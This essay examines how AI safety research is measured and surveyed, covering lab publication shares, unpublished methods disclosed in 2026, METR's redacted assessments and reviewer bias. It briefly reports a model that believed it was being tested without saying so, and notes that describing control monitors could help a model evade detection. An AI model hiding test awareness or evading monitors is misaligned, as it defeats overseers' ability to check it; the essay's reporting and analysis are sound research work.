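In a later study, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure how much of each company's output is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of publications, up to 2025, then used a Google language model to estimate from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to zero or one and fitted a curve to each company's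 share of safety work over time.

The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023. But a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on the *Alignment Science Blog*, which the program hadn't searched. Some of the decline may therefore be due to safety researchers publishing on a different website, and Finke agreed that the study needed a second version.

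Titles also often don't show whether a paper is about safety. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* does not mention safety, although the abstract describes using the method to audit a model before release. Rounding can make the count less accurate. If the language model gives each of ten papers a 40% chance of being about safety, about four of them should be, but the study would count none.

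The bigger difficulty is that safety's share of a company's publications depends on how much other research it publishes. Suppose a company runs 50 safety projects and 50 capabilities projects every year. In the first year it publishes 40 of the safety projects and 10 of the capabilities projects, so safety makes up 80% of its publications. In the second year it publishes 40 safety projects and 30 capabilities projects, and the share falls to 57%, even though the company is still running 50 of each.

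A commenter said that none of the companies publishes much about how it makes its main language models more capable, but Google DeepMind publishes freely on scientific uses of AI, which makes safety look like a smaller share of its research by comparison. Finke had assumed that most successful research would be published within about six months. The commenter replied that companies rarely share research that would improve the most advanced models, though many still readily publish commercially useful safety work. If so, published research overstates how much of the work on these models is about safety. Safety work may also be undercounted, since safety researchers at Google DeepMind had told Finke that it was harder for them to get resources or permission to publish.

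Finke acknowledged that a blog post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers are very different things to count. The study roughly shows what each company presents to the public, but it can't be used to rank the companies by how much safety research they do.

### What came to light in 2026

The paper on natural language autoencoders also shows how long a method can be in use before outsiders read about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) wanted to translate a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state, into ordinary language. They start with two copies of the model, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about what the model was representing.

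Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The paper appeared on 7 May 2026. METR (2026) reviewed an 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model, so staff were probably using the tool about three months before they published the method. A survey of papers published up to March would have missed the method.

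*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team wants these tools because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss what the model is doing. Lindsey adds that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An overview could list these monitors as interpretability research in use, a description that doesn't fit most papers on the subject, but it would need test results to report how well they work.

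Outsiders can sometimes learn more about unpublished research from an evaluator with special access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed METR data on how it trains its models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, and let METR interview staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.

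Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Someone who saw all of it might therefore become less certain.

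A company's public summary can also give a different impression from its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement left out most of this doubt, though it wasn't false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning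 threshold.

A report without redactions may still depend on evidence that nobody outside the company can check. An earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results.

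Secrecy is sometimes less of an obstacle. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Does no papers mean no work?

How much an absence of papers proves depends on how likely the company would have been to publish. Suppose someone thinks, before looking, that there is a 60% chance that a company works on a topic. If the company does, the chance that it publishes at least one paper is *q*. After a complete search finds nothing, the chance that the company works on the topic is

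0.6(1 − *q*) / (0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4).

For a topic that companies like to publish on, *q* might be 95%, and the chance falls from 60% to 7%. For a topic they prefer to keep secret, *q* might be 10%, and the chance falls only to 57%, so the search gives this person almost no information.

Searches aren't complete either. Conmy estimates that the IAPS survey found about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers. At that rate, a search would miss both papers on a topic with only two a quarter of the time, if the misses were independent. They may not be, because two papers on one topic could easily use the same unexpected word in their titles.

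The survey's zero for multi-agent safety is therefore stronger evidence that the companies did little work in that area than its zero for control is. Google DeepMind was already publishing on how AI systems interact, and a paper on making those interactions safer would probably not have revealed much sensitive information. So the companies probably did little work on multi-agent safety between 2022 and 2024, or at least little that they thought of in those terms. Control work may go unpublished because explaining how a company watches for misbehaving models could help an attacker, or a model trained on the explanation, to avoid detection. Still, the monitoring systems that METR's researchers tested in 2026 don't show that the companies were already working on them in 2024.

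Compilers could handle unpublished research better by writing "no papers found" instead of "no research" and saying where they looked. If they also record whether companies use each method, they could add whether anyone independent has tested it. They should keep this information separate from the count of papers, because companies choose what to reveal and a sentence in a blog post may describe the work of two people or fifty.

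Better information would have to come from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens there. The company proposes to publish how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If the evaluators also reported how much staff time and computing power went into safety research, compilers would no longer have to guess from publications, though someone would still have to decide how much RLHF work to include.

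## Do reviewers' affiliations and agendas shape what is included?

Most people who write overviews of AI safety are in the field themselves or know people who are. This helps them judge what they read, but it can also lead them to favour some work without intending to. What they already know, whom they ask for help, who pays them and what they are arguing for could each affect which work they include. It is usually easy to show that a reviewer was exposed to one of these influences, but much harder to show that it changed what they included.

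### What reviewers know

One example is the 2025 taxonomy by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The author acknowledged a likely bias towards familiar areas, was sure that some important topics were missing, and asked readers to suggest additions.

The taxonomy has 27 topics in seven groups. An eighth group briefly covers four more, including fairness, which the author considered relevant to safety but less associated with the word. The 27 include program synthesis (generating programs that meet a specification), neuro-symbolic integration (combining neural networks with logical rules) and probabilistic programming, none of which has its own heading in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. That review has a heading for the control of untrusted AIs, with 22 outputs. The taxonomy has no such topic, though its entries on monitoring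 and sandboxing are close to it.

These differences don't show that either overview is biased, because a taxonomy divides up a subject and an annual review covers what people published that year. Comparing several taxonomies would be more informative. One reader of the CHAI researcher's post had helped write a similar taxonomy the year before and suggested checking how well the two matched. If only one of five taxonomies includes a topic, that taxonomy's author may have included it because of their background.

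Reviewers also know some organisations better than others. A commenter on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* accepted that it was biased towards safety organisations rather than large ones, but thought DeepMind still benefited a lot. The commenter said the database listed most of DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness but ignored similar work from elsewhere. They argued that if papers by two outside researchers, Wong and Cohen, didn't qualify, about half of the DeepMind papers shouldn't either, because the topics were almost identical and some of the DeepMind papers built on Wong's.

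This is better evidence than the CHAI researcher's general admission, because the papers covered nearly the same subject and differed mainly in where their authors worked. The database was supposed to include only papers motivated by concern about transformative AI. An author's employer is a convenient clue to motive when there are hundreds of papers to sort, but someone who relies on it will tend to conclude that safety research happens mostly at safety organisations.

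### Whom they consult

Arb Research thanks 34 people for expert feedback, suggested sources or other help with its 2025 review. The review also lists at least 17 of them under a company or research agenda. For example, John Wentworth is one of five people listed under natural abstractions, the search for concepts that very different minds would share. Vanessa Kosoy is one of three listed under the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

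The acknowledgments don't record who suggested what, so they can't show that anyone got their own work added. People who lead an agenda are the obvious choice to check its entry, but they have a reason to want a generous description. The compilers could also only ask people they had heard of. If Arb Research recorded which links came from which adviser, readers could see whether advisers mostly recommended their own work.

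Reviewers can also get advice from other people's reading lists. *What holds AI safety together?* maps co-authorship across 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It checks its selection of papers against four lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, CHAI's recommended materials, a Harvard syllabus by Boaz Barak, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. Barak also works on safety at OpenAI, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

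Using four lists makes the map less dependent on any one person's taste, but it doesn't help with work that all four miss. The compilers then asked readers whether the graphs felt "intuitively accurate" and which papers were missing. The second question is more useful, since a graph could feel accurate to readers only because they know the same people as the compilers.

### AE Studio's invented titles

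Readers' comments can also correct mistakes, as they did for AE Studio, a software company whose alignment research team looks for neglected ideas that would make AI systems both safer and more capable. A commenter from AE Studio reported the invented titles in Arb Research's review, described earlier, and a nonexistent critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". The commenter said the titles sounded plausible and reflected themes in the team's work, and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem.

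As of February 2026, the entry on Shallow Review's own website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, did not contain the mistakes. It lists three papers with their authors: one on making AI agents more honest, one on the internal mechanics of language models, and one on models' reports of subjective experience. The entry has no correction notice, so it isn't clear whether this version ever had the wrong titles or, if it did, when they changed.

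The entry on AE Studio's approach no longer lists any critique, real or invented. Arb Research wants its review to help new researchers find the standing objections to each agenda, and some entries do this. The one on tests for deception reports the objection that the test scenarios are contrived. A newcomer comparing the two entries might think that nobody disagrees with AE Studio's approach. Somebody would have to look for a real critique to add, and AE Studio has little reason to.

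The mistake probably came from a language model, not from favouritism. AE Studio's staff noticed it in their own entry, just as Conmy noticed that Delaney and colleagues had missed papers by his team. A research group in Shanghai or a fairness researcher who never reads LessWrong is less likely to see an error and complain. Readers' corrections therefore make an overview more accurate mainly about groups that already follow the same websites as its compilers.

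### Who pays

Arb Research discloses that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the review. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". Anyone reviewing the field would have to cover some of its grantees. Arb Research names Coefficient Giving as a funder of work on unlearning and on aligning systems of several AIs. Its entries on testing models' weapons knowledge and situational awareness use the name Open Philanthropy instead, so a reader counting the funder's appearances would have to know that both names refer to the same organisation.

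A funder can influence a review without giving instructions. It might choose reviewers who already share its view of the field, or reviewers might avoid criticising work by its other grantees because they hope for another grant. There is no evidence that either happened here. A first step in looking for it would be to check how much safety research the funder supports in general. In one tracker of AI safety papers, 120 of the roughly 2,300 papers with retrievable full text, or about 5%, credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments, and ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, another philanthropic funder. The true shares may be higher because not every paper names its funders.

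There is also some evidence that funders don't fully determine what gets researched or written. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 17 research directions through about 115 organisations, finds that funding and research attention don't match. This might only mean that grants take time to produce research. Transformer names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, yet its article criticises the network of researchers and organisations that Coefficient Giving supports.

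Medical journals usually ask review authors to declare payments from drug companies. The conflict of interest is easy to see, because the company may sell the drug that the review recommends. A charity that funds an AI safety overview usually has nothing to sell, but it has opinions about which problems matter and past grants to justify. Readers would therefore benefit from knowing the funder's research priorities as well as its name.

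Funding can also shape the field without biasing an overview of it. Transformer reports that Hendrycks called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers. Arb Research lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, an interpretability method that breaks a model's activity into recognisable concepts, and 33 under reverse engineering. If Hendrycks is right, these long lists accurately describe a field with the wrong priorities. The length of a list is therefore not evidence that a topic deserves so much work.

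### A community with its own funders and books

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond individual reviewers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (a view that gives great moral weight to the far future). They think these groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: building a community through web forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, doing research, and running prize competitions.

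They use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how these activities reinforce each other. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings.

Ahmed described the community's shared reading on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Besides *Superintelligence*, it includes Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the long-term future. She said the community has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, and that its members post research on forums without peer review and build on each other's work very quickly.

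If this is right, a reviewer's background reading, advisers and funder may all come from the same network, so consulting 50 people instead of ten would help less than it seems. Such a network can also keep to itself. Transformer reports that when David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

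However, the evidence for shared funding depends on how Ahmed and her colleagues searched for the community. She said on the podcast that they started with the FTX Future Fund, which funded effective altruist and longtermist projects until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Organisations found through one funder's grants are bound to share a funder. The search could easily miss a university researcher who makes image classifiers more robust and has never applied for such a grant. Ahmed and her colleagues can therefore tell us a lot about how this community works, but not what share of safety researchers belong to it.

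Kevin Frazier, a law professor, cites Ahmed and her colleagues in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) and agrees that the community has influence. But he says it can't easily be dismissed as insular, because its members come from many countries and disciplines and have different financial interests in AI.

Frazier's evidence contradicts theirs less than his conclusion suggests. He attributes the community's international support partly to effective altruism's chapters around the world, which is what one would expect if a single movement had spread. He also defines the community loosely, by shared concerns, and supports his claim that it is diverse by citing people who may never have called themselves members. People grouped this way are bound to have less in common than the grantees of one fund.

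A reader of Transformer replied more specifically that participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, publish at the main conferences. The tracker of safety papers gives this some support. It lists 48 papers under MATS, more than under any other organisation, though it counts a fellowship programme even if a paper mentions it only in the acknowledgments.

Publishing at a conference exposes work to outside reviewers but doesn't show that its authors know the outside literature. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability "rediscover" existing methods. If the people compiling an overview have read the same things as the newcomers, they could list the newcomers' version of a method and miss the original.

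### What reviewers are arguing for

Critics of the AI safety community have commitments of their own. Ahmed called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and said institutions had fallen for the hype about AI risk. Her team's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the issue's introduction argues that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Readers should know about these commitments, just as they should know who paid for Arb Research's review, but the commitments don't make the paper wrong.

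The same applies to overviews that argue for a definition of AI safety, because choosing evidence for them also requires a definition. The field looked broad when Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "robust" and narrow when Riedel and Deibel tested for motive, partly because of each team's aims.

*Safetywashing* defines safety goals as separable from general capability, which would probably exclude much of what AE Studio looks for. Arb Research gives AE Studio's approach its own heading. Someone who read only one of the two accounts wouldn't learn that people disagree about whether such work counts as technical AI safety.

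Reviewers don't always apply the definition they prefer, so knowing their preference is not enough to predict the result of their count. Silva and Oduro, who state their standpoint openly, think the dominant idea of safety is too narrow, but they used a narrow definition for their count to test that idea. They call their definitions "our main design decision".

Wanting to defend a definition doesn't make it wrong either, but it is a mistake to use a count as evidence for the definition that produced it. Suppose 1,000 papers include 300 on fairness, 250 on robustness, 150 on interpretability, 100 on control and 200 on unrelated subjects. Someone with a narrow definition counts only the 250 papers on interpretability and control, and reports that interpretability is the largest topic in AI safety. Someone with a broad definition counts the 800 papers on all four topics, and reports that fairness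 is the largest.

Reviewers could check their conclusions by applying a rival definition to the same papers. In this example, there is more work on interpretability than on control under both definitions. The largest topic depends on the definition, so a careful reviewer would name it only together with the definition used.

### How to measure favouritism

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often the compilers of AI safety overviews cite their own work. The rate alone would not reveal much. If 8% of a review's references are to its authors' papers, the authors may be promoting themselves or may have written 8% of the relevant research.

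A better measure is an over-representation ratio:

share of the overview's works that come from the reviewers' own organisations ÷ share of works from those organisations in an independent pool

The independent pool should contain everything that meets the overview's stated rule. People who had no part in the overview should collect it, using their own searches, and they should judge each work without seeing who wrote it. The numbers in this example are invented:

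| | Works | From the reviewers' organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pool | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Overview | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The ratio is 10% ÷ 5% = 2, so the reviewers' organisations appear twice as often as they would if the overview had drawn evenly from the pool. Chance is unlikely to explain this. A random selection of 400 works would include about 20 from those organisations on average, and usually between 12 and 28. A short reading list is harder to test. If four of 40 works came from the reviewers' organisations, the ratio would still be 2, but a random selection would include at least four such works about 14% of the time.

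A high ratio can also have innocent explanations, the most important of which is that the pool may be too broad. Suppose only 900 of the 2,000 works meet the overview's rule, and 90 of those come from the reviewers' organisations. Those organisations' share of the proper pool is then 10%, and the ratio falls to 1. This could easily happen if the reviewers work at places that specialise in what the overview covers.

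The organisations' research might also be better than average, which would matter if the overview lists only the best work. Comparing works with similar numbers of citations would partly account for this, but the reviewers' colleagues may be the people citing them. The organisations may also publish on websites that the reviewers searched, while others publish elsewhere. The overview would then be unbalanced even though the reviewers hadn't favoured their colleagues on purpose.

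The way affiliations are counted can also change the answer. The tracker of safety papers counts 42 papers for Google DeepMind if each paper belongs to one main organisation, and 107 if any author's affiliation counts. Using one method for the overview and the other for the pool could make the ratio about two and a half times too high or too low.

A ratio of 1 wouldn't rule out favouritism, because reviewers can favour people outside their own organisations. But the same calculation works for other groups, such as a review's named advisers or its funder's grantees. If 10% of an overview's papers credited Open Philanthropy, compared with 5% of the tracker's, the ratio would be 2. For Arb Research's review, the pool would also have to include blog posts, which often have no acknowledgments to check.

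A ratio of this kind can't separate favouritism from real differences in quality. A small experiment could do better, with two teams from different organisations applying the same written rule to the same 200 works, half from each organisation. Suppose each team accepts 80 of its own organisation's works but 60 of the other's. Quality can't explain why each team accepted more of its own organisation's works, because both teams judged the same set. Familiarity still might, because people can often tell what a colleague's vague abstract means. The teams could test for that by reading the disputed works in full and judging them again.
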